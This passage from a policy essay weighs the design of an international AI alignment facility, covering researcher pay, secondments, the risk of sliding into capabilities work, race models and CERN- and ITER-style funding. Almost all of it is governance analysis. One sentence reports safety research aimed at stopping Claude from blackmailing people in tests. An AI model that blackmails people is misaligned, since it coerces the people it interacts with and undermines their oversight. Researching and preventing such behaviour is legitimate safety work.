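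Replacing researchers who leave is easier in biology than in alignment, because universities train thousands of new biologists every year. An alignment facility with 200 researchers who stay four years on average would need 50 new ones a year, or about one in twelve of the people McAleese counted. It couldn't keep that up by hiring established alignment researchers, so it would have to train people from machine learning, mathematics and physics. Training them would take experienced staff away from their own research in the first few years, but it would also make the field larger.

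Many of the people who left would probably go to AI companies. That would be a success if they joined safety teams and took the facility's methods with them, but a poor use of public money if they mostly worked on products. The facility would also need some people to stay, especially the engineers who ran its computers and maintained its research software.

### What researchers earn

Company pay varies enormously. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, but such offers are rare. An average the Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI that December is a better guide to typical pay. For government pay, *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job advertisement from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the full scale.

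| Employer | What the figure covers | Amount a year | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Average share awards per employee, on top of salary | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| CERN, 2025 | Average cost of the staff assigned to the LHC machine | CHF 199,000 | about $240,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Pay for researchers and engineers | £65,000–£145,000 | $87,000–$195,000 |
| EMBL, 2025 | Average cost per person, including students | €120,000 | about $135,000 |
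| US National Institutes of Health, 2025 | Minimum pay for a new postdoctoral fellow | $62,000 | $62,000 |
| British universities | Typical pay for a postdoctoral researcher | £40,000–£50,000 | $54,000–$67,000 |

The CERN and EMBL figures are staff spending divided by the number of people. They probably include pension contributions, so the pay itself is lower. The EMBL figure comes from its *Annual Report 2025*.

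The British institute can pay as much as it does only because it adds a "technical allowance" to base salaries. At the top of its scale, the allowance adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605, for a total of £145,000. CERN ties its pay more closely to the public sector. It says its annual review follows the cost of living in Geneva and civil service pay in Switzerland and the larger member states, and that this led to a provisional rise of 1% for 2026. A facility using the same formula would fall further behind the companies whenever their share prices rose.

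A treaty could help by exempting salaries from national income tax, as is usual for staff of international organisations. In Britain, a tax-free salary of £145,000 would be worth about as much as a taxed salary of £250,000. American citizens would still owe American tax on much of their salary.

Matching the companies' pay for 200 researchers, at $1.5 million each, would cost $300 million a year, compared with about $40 million at the top of the British pay scale. Few ministers would want to defend salaries like that, and the companies could always raise their offers.

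### The UK institute's record

The British institute has still hired good people. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to the government's answer to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute has also recruited for research close to alignment. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertises posts on the Model Transparency team, whose staff work with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

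The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the British institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". Its London location probably helped, because DeepMind has its headquarters there and its researchers could join the government without moving house. A facility in a city with no AI companies would have to persuade researchers and their families to move. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says hiring from DeepMind and other leading laboratories also helped the institute win the companies' trust.

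It is harder to tell how long people stay, because there seems to be no public turnover figure. Some early staff have left. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports the departure of Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member. Herbie Bradley, who helped set the institute up, is founding an AI company in San Francisco, according to CEPA. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, still helps the field by running programmes for safety researchers at an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Three people are too few to show a trend.

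The institute also depends on a single government. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's new government has broken up the department that ran it. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models. A treaty organisation would be better protected from this, because no single member could reorganise it.

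### Reasons other than money

The institute advertises early access to several frontier models, plenty of compute, chances to publish and no product pressure. Companies can match most of these attractions. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained, and that the institute keeps much of its research private. Someone who wanted to test new training methods on an unfinished Claude model would still have to work at Anthropic. The facility's access agreements would therefore affect recruitment as well as research.

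Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI suggests that compute matters to some researchers. But Anthropic could offer him a safety team and company pay as well as a lot of compute. A facility that appealed only to researchers' sense of mission would compete with employers that also appeal to it.

The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each of a group of young biologists had received and found that employers who let them publish offered roughly 25% less. If alignment researchers value publishing as much, a facility could attract them with somewhat lower pay than a secretive company, but a 25% discount wouldn't cover a gap of a million dollars.

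Easier visas might be a cheaper way to attract researchers. Host countries usually give staff of international organisations and their families a special residence status, without the ordinary work-permit process. In September 2025, by contrast, the United States announced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. EMBL has no nationality restrictions for group leaders, and nearly a third of its personnel come from outside its member states. An alignment facility that wanted to hire as freely would need the agreement of the governments that vet its staff.

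### Would they come home?

Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about recruitment. They argue that bridge powers could "call home" a large share of the leading researchers with good salaries, enough compute and an inspiring purpose. As evidence, they cite a count that found 87 of 100 leading researchers had ties outside the United States and China.

Abecassis and colleagues got this figure from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. In October 2025 they took the 100 most-cited people whose profiles had the tag "machine learning" and looked up where each came from and worked. They counted anyone who was born or worked in a third country. The 87 therefore include long-settled emigrants, but also people who already work in Toronto or Paris and wouldn't need to be called home. They could also include people from Russia or Iran, which are unlikely to join such a partnership.

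The list isn't a good sample of the people an alignment facility would want either. Citations build up over a career, so the list favours senior researchers with famous older papers. Researchers also choose their own tags, and someone who works on alignment might not use this one. The figure does show that a substantial share of the field's best-known people were born or work outside the United States and China, so a partnership of other countries would have personal ties to draw on.

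People might not act on those ties. More than 70% of foreign students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering are still in the country five years later, according to surveys by the US National Science Foundation. China has tried to get its scientists back with the Young Thousand Talents programme, which offers them money and laboratories. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied it in 2023 and found that it attracted strong young scientists but generally not the very best. Those who returned published more as leaders of their groups than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, largely because they had more funding and bigger teams.

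So a well-equipped facility might do better with promising researchers in their early thirties than with the hundred most famous ones. Before building anything, its founders could also show 50 researchers a draft contract that specifies the salary, location and model access, and ask who would sign. If 20 said yes, that would be much better evidence than the 87.

### Borrowing people from companies

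The facility could also ask companies to lend it researchers. Researchers on secondment would keep their company salaries and shares, so the facility wouldn't have to match that pay. They would later return with methods their companies might use. The UK institute already takes some staff this way. Dual appointments can last longer. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for about ten years.

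Suppose OpenAI lends the facility a researcher for a year. If she tests an OpenAI model, she is judging the company that will decide her next promotion, and a bad result could lower the value of her shares. If she works on a Claude checkpoint, she sees a competitor's secrets, and Anthropic would have good reason to object. She could still study open-weight models, build research software or help write a protocol for several companies to follow. In a facility with separate open and restricted zones, secondments would therefore suit the open zone but be much less useful in the restricted one.

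Former company employees raise a similar problem because many own shares. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a decision he called "expensive". According to the New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion.

A facility that made every researcher sell any shares in a former employer would lose some good candidates. It could instead let them keep the shares but bar them from working on that employer's models. However, bad news about a rival could also raise the value of their shares, so they might have to avoid rivals' models too. With only a handful of frontier developers, that would leave them little to do. Host governments could make the requirement to sell less of a burden by delaying the tax on the sale, as the United States does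 for federal officials who have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

Researchers will also take what they have learned with them when they leave. Companies should welcome new hires who know better ways to detect deception, but they would object if a researcher told a competitor how their next model works. The facility could pay researchers who had studied closed models to wait six months before joining another developer, by which time much of what they knew would be out of date. If 25 people a year left for companies, this would cost about £1.8 million at the top British salary.

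Some candidates would refuse a job that made them wait before joining an AI company, and the wait would be hard to enforce against anyone who moved to California, where courts rarely uphold such agreements. The facility could reasonably drop the requirement for a researcher who joined the safety team of the company whose models she had studied, since she would know few secrets that the company didn't.

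## Would it turn into a capabilities lab?

Researchers who left for AI companies might take with them some methods that make models more capable as well as safer. The facility could also start building powerful AI itself. Its scientists might decide they had to train frontier models in order to study them, or its member governments might want products or weapons in return for their funding.

### The case of human feedback

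People who worry that safety research speeds up AI usually point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard part of training chatbots. People compare two of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. They were working on the alignment problem of how to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down.

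RLHF also made language models much more useful. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

Christiano defended his team's work on RLHF in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study its failures or build better ones. Some harder proposals, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work, use much of the same machinery. He also thinks others would have developed RLHF anyway, so his team mostly made it happen sooner. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between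 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and that this was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano thought OpenAI could have got a similar result by training the model on examples of good conversations. When they compared figures, they found they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2–5% of the total. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size might bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, and that never releasing ChatGPT would have slowed progress by one to four weeks. Habryka expected a larger effect because more of this money would go directly into building human-level AI.

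These are all guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. Another commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefit was small too. Christiano answered that it matters when and how researchers do something, even if someone else would eventually have done it. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm from RLHF as well as the benefit.

The facility could use the same reasoning to choose its topics. Companies will pay for methods that make their products better, so public money does little more than speed up that work. It adds more where a fix is expensive, makes a product slightly less attractive, or deals with a fault that customers don't notice.

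### How closely safety scores follow ability

It isn't always obvious which topics those are. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model a capabilities score, which was the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order was the same, and −100% means it was reversed.

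| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
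| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So a company could improve its results on the first four safety benchmarks just by training a bigger model, and then advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on sycophancy, however.

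The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of research topic. Ren and colleagues also looked at calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration had a 20% correlation with the language models' accuracy, and another had a 95.5% correlation.

These figures show that more capable models did better on certain tests, not that a method for improving the test result makes a model more capable. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good. The models they tested are now more than two years old. Still, a facility that reported better results on a test like TruthfulQA should have to show that it hadn't just used a stronger model.

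Chen and colleagues tested whether each new method damaged the model's other abilities. The facility could run the same tests to find methods that greatly improve those abilities, and review those methods more carefully before publishing them.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a fund would pay only for projects whose correlation with capabilities, measured following Ren and colleagues, stayed below a limit. The limit could be looser while dangerous systems were far from being deployed, and would have to be tighter if a lot of safety work remained. The rule seems hard to apply to new research, because Ren and colleagues needed scores from dozens of models on an existing benchmark, and a team with a new idea in interpretability has neither the scores nor the benchmark. A strict limit might also have excluded RLHF,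 which Christiano considers a necessary first step.

Alignment methods can also be dangerous without making a model more capable. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some of them plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a method that gives a developer fine control over a model gives the same control to a dictator or thief who gets hold of it. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk, which a facility with publication reviewers could easily require. It also calls for research on preventing an AI takeover without such fine control.

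### When safer systems invite more risk

Safety research could fail to reduce risk even if it had no other uses, because people sometimes take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies the idea to AI companies, using a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues.

Suppose a company will accept at most a 5% risk of disaster from a new AI system. It can release a careful version with a 5% risk or a more powerful version with a 10% risk, so it releases the careful one. The facility then publishes a method that halves both risks. The powerful version now has a 5% risk, so the company releases that instead, and the risk is the same as before.

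If the company had been reckless enough to release the powerful version from the start, the method would have cut the risk from 10% to 5%. In this kind of model, safety research is therefore most useful when companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. Safety research also helps if the improvement is large enough, since a method that cut both risks by 90% would leave even the powerful version with a risk of 1%.

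The argument needs several assumptions:

- The company knows the risks well enough to trade them against performance.
- It can still gain performance by accepting more risk.
- The safety method also works on the more powerful version.
- No regulator stops the company from releasing that version.

The first assumption is doubtful for AI, since nobody can reliably tell a 5% risk of disaster from a 10% one. A company that badly underestimates the danger is probably already close to its maximum performance, so a better safety method would reduce the risk. Modeling Cooperation says that a safety improvement can raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

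*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains and extends an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that shows why companies would accept the risk. Each team starts with some capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins and avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster.

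Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect s × (1 − e). If it cuts its own safety to just below s − d, it wins and can expect about s − d. The leader can therefore raise its safety level only until these are equal:

s = d ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the lead halves, the risk rises to 80%. If enmity halves instead, the risk falls to 20%.

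A facility could affect both numbers. If its findings helped weaker developers catch up, the lead would shrink and the leader would have more reason to cut corners. If rival governments ran the facility together and came to mind each other's success less, enmity would fall. These percentages aren't forecasts. *Information in risky technology races*, a post about a related model, warns against relying too much on any one model, including its own.

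### Borrow frontier models or train them?

The idea that a safety body must itself do dangerous work goes back to the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the American government asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they said they didn't think inspections alone would work. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority to own and run the dangerous parts of the industry, including the plants that made material for bombs. Countries and companies would keep the safer parts.

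*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which proposed an international atomic authority, predicted that good scientists would be much more willing to join an organisation that developed a new field than one that only policed it. The report also argued that the authority would have to know the subject thoroughly, or it might miss a new danger. Dean Acheson's committee, which passed the proposal on, expected the authority to take over research on explosives in the plan's final stage. The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch changed it before presenting it to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected his version.

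OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society. If the facility accepted this argument, it would have to train frontier models and compete with AI companies. It could borrow models instead, but it would then depend on companies whose products it might have to criticise.

The argument from 1946 doesn't apply well to an alignment facility, though. The authority would have had a monopoly on dangerous work, so doing that work wouldn't have added a competitor. A facility that trained frontier models while companies kept training their own would be competing with them.

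In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm spends a larger share on speed as the number of firms grows. But a public project that put safety ahead of speed might make private competitors more cautious too, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work.

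The project would have to keep those priorities while it was behind its rivals, which people find difficult. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. A facility that started from nothing would be behind for years, and its members would see rivals announce better models every few months. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising a safety-conscious developer doesn't reliably improve safety unless that developer is much more careful than its competitors.

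A new developer could also speed up AI progress, which would leave alignment researchers less time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The facility could keep much of its expertise without training a frontier model. Its researchers could train small models from scratch, plant faults in them, and continue training larger open-weight models or borrowed checkpoints. They would learn less about the problems of very large training runs, so some of them would need to spend time at companies. That would still take far fewer resources than building a frontier model to rival those companies' models.

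Governments might still be tempted to have one facility both develop frontier AI and research its safety. Ho and colleagues suggest that a public organisation set up to develop frontier AI would probably do safety research as well, and could easily become a leading safety project with extra funding. A finance minister might prefer to pay for one institution instead of two. But whenever money was short, the safety team would have to compete with the next training run for funding, as it does in a company.

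### What governments want for their money

In Europe, the CERN label has helped raise money mainly for capabilities and scientific applications. The proposals that began in 2018 were for a public research centre. In Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing sites where scientists and companies are meant to build advanced models. She compared the project, a partnership between governments and companies, to a CERN for AI.

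The Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, that November with €107 million. RAISE is a virtual institute with no central laboratory. It coordinates funding, data and computing power for scientists who use AI in their work, and supports research on AI itself, including how to make frontier AI safe. The Frontier AI Initiative, announced a month earlier, brings companies and researchers together to build stronger European models. It includes a competition to train a large open model on public supercomputers.

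Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne's board, complain that the Commission has taken over a popular phrase and changed its meaning. They describe the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers and the science programme as largely a bundle of grant calls. They want member states to found a real research centre by treaty, independent of the Commission.

Neither side in this dispute is mainly concerned with alignment. Hoos and Irgens want Europe to regain its "technological sovereignty", and the Commission wants Europe to be more competitive. Europe had no safety institution to begin with, so this isn't an example of one drifting into capabilities work. It does show which arguments persuade politicians to spend money on AI. If an alignment facility used the same arguments to get its first budget, it would have to produce something competitive by the time it asked for its second.

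### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best examples of actual drift are companies. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. They wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole and said their research would be free from the need to make money. Backers pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They set up a company under the non-profit's control, limited the first investors' profits to 100 times what they put in, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. A year later Microsoft got an exclusive licence to the technology behind GPT-3. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the limit on profits as part of a restructuring that left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares.

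Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research and didn't release it to the public until March 2023. It also said it generally didn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. By late 2026 it was making some of the most capable models in the world.

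Critics say Anthropic has sped up the race it warns about. Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming regardless of what the company does, so it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety. It also argues that some dangers appear only in the strongest models, and that a leading company can set standards that others follow.

Good evidence supports the research argument. Kutasov and colleagues needed Anthropic's unfinished models to work out how to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests. The claim that powerful AI would arrive just as soon without Anthropic is much harder to judge, and every other developer could make the same claim. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests why such a company might be sincere and still race. A firm may keep going even if it expects human-level AI to do more harm than good, because its rivals will continue and it would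 suffer in a disaster either way.

At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. He added that enforcing one would be very hard (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

A facility founded now would have less reason to build its own models than Anthropic had in 2021. Several companies already have the strong models that safety researchers want to study, and the facility could try to get access to them. Using those models would also let it avoid the costs that led OpenAI to seek investors.

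### Euratom and the opposite failure

A joint institution can also become unimportant if its members keep the valuable work for themselves. Six European states founded Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. Its Joint Research Centre had laboratories in Italy, Belgium, West Germany and the Netherlands. But the larger members also had national programmes and companies that hoped to sell reactors, so they kept the most promising designs at home.

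The centre's main project was ORGEL, a heavy-water reactor cooled by an organic liquid. No member built a full-scale version. By the late 1960s the governments couldn't agree on a new five-year programme, and the centre relied on annual budgets until 1973. It then moved into other subjects, such as the environment, and now mostly gives the Commission scientific advice.

For a facility that borrows its models, neglect seems a greater danger than drift into capabilities work. Companies could lend it old models and governments could send their best researchers to national institutes, while both continued to support international cooperation in public. To guard against this, the access agreements could set a maximum age for borrowed models, perhaps six months. If companies repeatedly exceeded that limit, the members would know early that the facility wasn't getting the models it needed.

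The facility might also avoid becoming a developer because a government that wants its own frontier model would probably rather build it with national companies than share it with twenty partners. CERN's ban on military work has lasted for more than seventy years partly because members that want weapons research can do it in their own laboratories.

### Rules that might hold

**A ban on large training runs** would be the simplest rule to put in the charter. It could limit each new model to 10²⁴ calculations, enough to train a good model with about eight billion parameters. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips would need about a month to do that many calculations. Researchers could still build small models to study, but none close to the frontier.

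A fixed limit would become weaker over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Cheaper chips wouldn't weaken a limit on the number of calculations, but better algorithms would let the facility train a stronger model every year within the limit.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* anticipated a similar problem and said the authority would need a way to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as knowledge changed. The facility's members could use a similar clause in the charter to weaken the ban, so the limit should be harder to raise than to lower. For example, a simple majority could lower it, but raising it could require every member to agree.

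The ban also wouldn't cover further training of an existing model, which is a cheaper way to build a powerful one. The facility couldn't prohibit this, because alignment researchers need to do it. Instead, the charter could forbid the facility from offering any modified frontier model to customers or governments, and require staff to delete each one when the experiment ends.

**A limit on the number of chips** is harder to evade than a ban on certain uses. In a year, 1,000 H200s running at a typical 40% of their maximum speed could do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Matching its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 would take about 40 years with 1,000 chips, but about five months with 100,000. So a facility with a few thousand chips could do a lot of compute-intensive interpretability research but couldn't keep up with frontier developers.

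The limit would have to cover rented chips and computing time donated by members, or the facility could get around it with a cloud contract. Staff would keep asking for more chips, often for good reasons, since models are getting bigger and more expensive to study. The members could allow extra chips for analysing models but not for training them, as long as someone checked how the chips were used.

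Outside auditors could read the records of every large computing job to check that the facility stays within a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. With 1,000 chips, the facility could reach that limit in a month, so an annual report would come far too late.

Fudenberg and Koh show why speed matters, using a model of two firms that would each like to stop a dangerous race if the other did. If each firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster. If they find out quickly enough, they always stop eventually, though they overshoot by a time roughly proportional to the delay in finding out. The model isn't about audits, but companies and countries outside the facility would be in a similar position. They might suspect it of secretly building a powerful AI model, which would give them a reason to hurry.

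Auditors should measure how much computation the facility uses and also test what its models can do. According to the survey of earlier work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

Someone also needs the power to act on what the auditors find. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors objected, and he was back within five days. A facility's own board might be just as weak against a popular director who wanted to train a bigger model.

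Companies that lent models to the facility could withdraw them if it became a competitor. This is one of the more reliable safeguards, because the companies would have a strong incentive to use it. But a company could also threaten to withdraw its model to stop research that embarrassed it, so the access agreement should allow withdrawal only after independent auditors have confirmed a breach.

**Limits on intellectual property** would reduce the temptation to make money. If members could license the facility's inventions cheaply, as Ho and colleagues suggest, some would press for research that helped their own industries. The charter could instead require free licences for everyone and forbid exclusive ones. CERN did something like this in 1993, when it put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain.

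Free licences would work only if the members paid the whole budget. A facility that needed licence income to cover its salaries would soon start looking for products. Free licences would also give every developer any finding that made models more capable, so the facility would still need to review its papers before publishing them.

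## Who would pay, and could it open in time?

If members paid the whole budget and gave the findings away, countries that contributed nothing would benefit too. The findings would be a public good, because nobody can easily stop others from using them and one country's use doesn't leave less for the rest. Even governments willing to pay could spend years negotiating, and the facility might open too late to be useful.

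### Why safety research may be underfunded

Suppose a method for detecting deception would be worth €10 million to each of 20 countries and cost €50 million to develop. It would be worth €200 million to them together, but a country that paid for it alone would lose €40 million. Companies are also tempted to wait for someone else to pay, since a company that funds the method and publishes it also helps its competitors.

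Companies still pay for safety research that improves their products, as RLHF did. The public-good argument is strongest for research that mostly helps others, such as checking a competitor's results or studying rare failures that would harm everyone.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett separates public goods that one country can supply for everyone from those that depend on whoever does least. Finding a safety method is mostly the first kind, so a country that expects to gain enough may pay for it alone. Britain already spends about £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute, even though other countries can use what it publishes. Applying the method is closer to the second kind, because one careless developer could cause a disaster however much the others spend. Joint funding can help find a method when the research is too expensive for one country, but it does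 little to ensure that every developer applies it.

### Cash at CERN, components at ITER

CERN's members mostly pay in cash, in proportion to their national income averaged over three recent years:

contribution = budget × the state's income ÷ the total income of all members

Germany, which has the biggest economy of CERN's member states, pays about a fifth of the members' contributions. The Council can cap any one state's share. CERN's managers decide what to buy, although members watch how many contracts their own companies win.

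The formula gives CERN a steady income, but it doesn't automatically pay for a new machine. Feresin (2026) reports in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that funding for CERN's next collider isn't settled, even though the scientific case for it is.

ITER has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe, as host, agreed to cover five-elevenths of the construction cost, and the other six one-eleventh each. The members pay only about a tenth of the total in cash and contribute the rest in kind, as equipment or staff. Each member's factories build parts of the reactor and ship them to the site in southern France.

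The members chose this arrangement because they wanted their own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor. The arrangement also made the project easier to defend at home, since most of each member's money stayed in its own economy.

### What went wrong at ITER

Mikhail Gorbachev proposed joint work on fusion to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Engineers began designing the reactor in 1988. The United States left the project in 1999 because of its cost, then rejoined in 2003. The members then spent about two years arguing over whether to build it in France or Japan. They signed the treaty in November 2006, 21 years after the summit.

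| When the estimate was made | Approximate construction cost | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | €5 billion | 2016 |
| 2010 | €15 billion | 2019 |
| 2016 | More than €20 billion | 2025 |
| 2024 | €25 billion | 2034 |

These totals are uncertain because members don't have to report what they spend on their own components. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the full cost at $65 billion, a figure ITER disputed. The 2034 date is for a more complete machine than the earlier dates were.

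The in-kind system slowed ITER partly because members wanted experience with the most advanced parts and so divided some of them between countries. South Korea and Europe, for example, each make some of the nine steel sections that form the reactor's vessel. Six members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. Engineers therefore had to get several factories, under different managers, to produce parts that matched to within millimetres.

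The treaty also fixed how much credit each member would get for a part, whatever it actually cost. If ITER's engineers changed the design, the member making the part usually had to cover the extra cost, which gave that member a reason to object. The director-general had little money to offer and couldn't give orders to the members' procurement agencies. After a critical review in 2013, ITER set up a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

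ITER had more problems when the parts arrived. In 2022 it reported that the edges of some Korean vessel sections were misshapen and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. The following year workers had to lift a module weighing more than 1,000 tonnes back out of the reactor pit for repairs.

ITER would probably have been late anyway. Nobody had built such a reactor before, the first estimates were optimistic, and the pandemic closed factories. CERN also uses in-kind contributions, but hasn't had such long delays. The United States, which isn't a member, supplied equipment worth about $531 million for the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors. One of the American-built magnets failed a pressure test in 2007, but CERN and its partners repaired it and the others within months. CERN had designed the machine, managed its construction and paid for most of it, so it didn't have to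 renegotiate the project each time something broke.

An alignment facility can avoid most of ITER's problem because it needs standard chips, which any member can buy with cash. Frontier models are different. For example, only Anthropic can supply an unfinished Claude checkpoint. The founders should probably treat model access as a separate obligation and collect money for everything else. If the United States could count access to American models towards its contribution, officials would have to agree on how much a few months of access to a checkpoint was worth, and the facility might be unable to pay salaries even though members had met their contributions on paper.

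### How long it might take to open

| Institution | First proposal | Formal start | First results | Years from proposal to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | 1958 | About 9 |
| ITER | November 1985 | October 2007 | 2034 or later | At least 48 |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | May 2024 | About 1 |

CERN's first results came from a small accelerator finished in 1957, which physicists used the next year to observe a rare decay of particles called pions. ITER's dates are for its treaty and its planned start of research. The British institute's first results came from tests of five language models, which took much less preparation than building a reactor.

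The comparison is also unfair to a joint facility because one government could set up the British institute by itself, inside an existing department, using models that companies agreed to let it test. A joint facility would need several governments to agree on a site, budget, director, voting rules and security vetting. CERN's founders took almost five years to get from the first proposal to a treaty in force.

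CERN's founders started work before the treaty was ready, though. In February 1952 eleven countries signed a short provisional agreement, and that same year a temporary council chose Geneva as the site and had teams designing accelerators. An alignment facility could likewise hire people and rent computers while lawyers finished the treaty.

Petropoulos and colleagues think a treaty organisation like CERN would take too long to set up. They recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership that the EU can create under its existing treaties. Their example is EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for European researchers. It became operational ten months after the Commission proposed it, but its first supercomputer, in Slovenia, didn't open until April 2021, more than three years after the proposal. EuroHPC has also struggled to hire specialists and had only 36 staff at the end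 of 2023. Countries outside the EU can join a Joint Undertaking only if they are associated with EU research programmes, so joining would be much easier for Norway than for Kenya.

With a provisional agreement and rented chips, the facility's open zone could perhaps be running within two years. The restricted zone for closed weights would take longer because companies would want to inspect its security first.

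### What each design would cost

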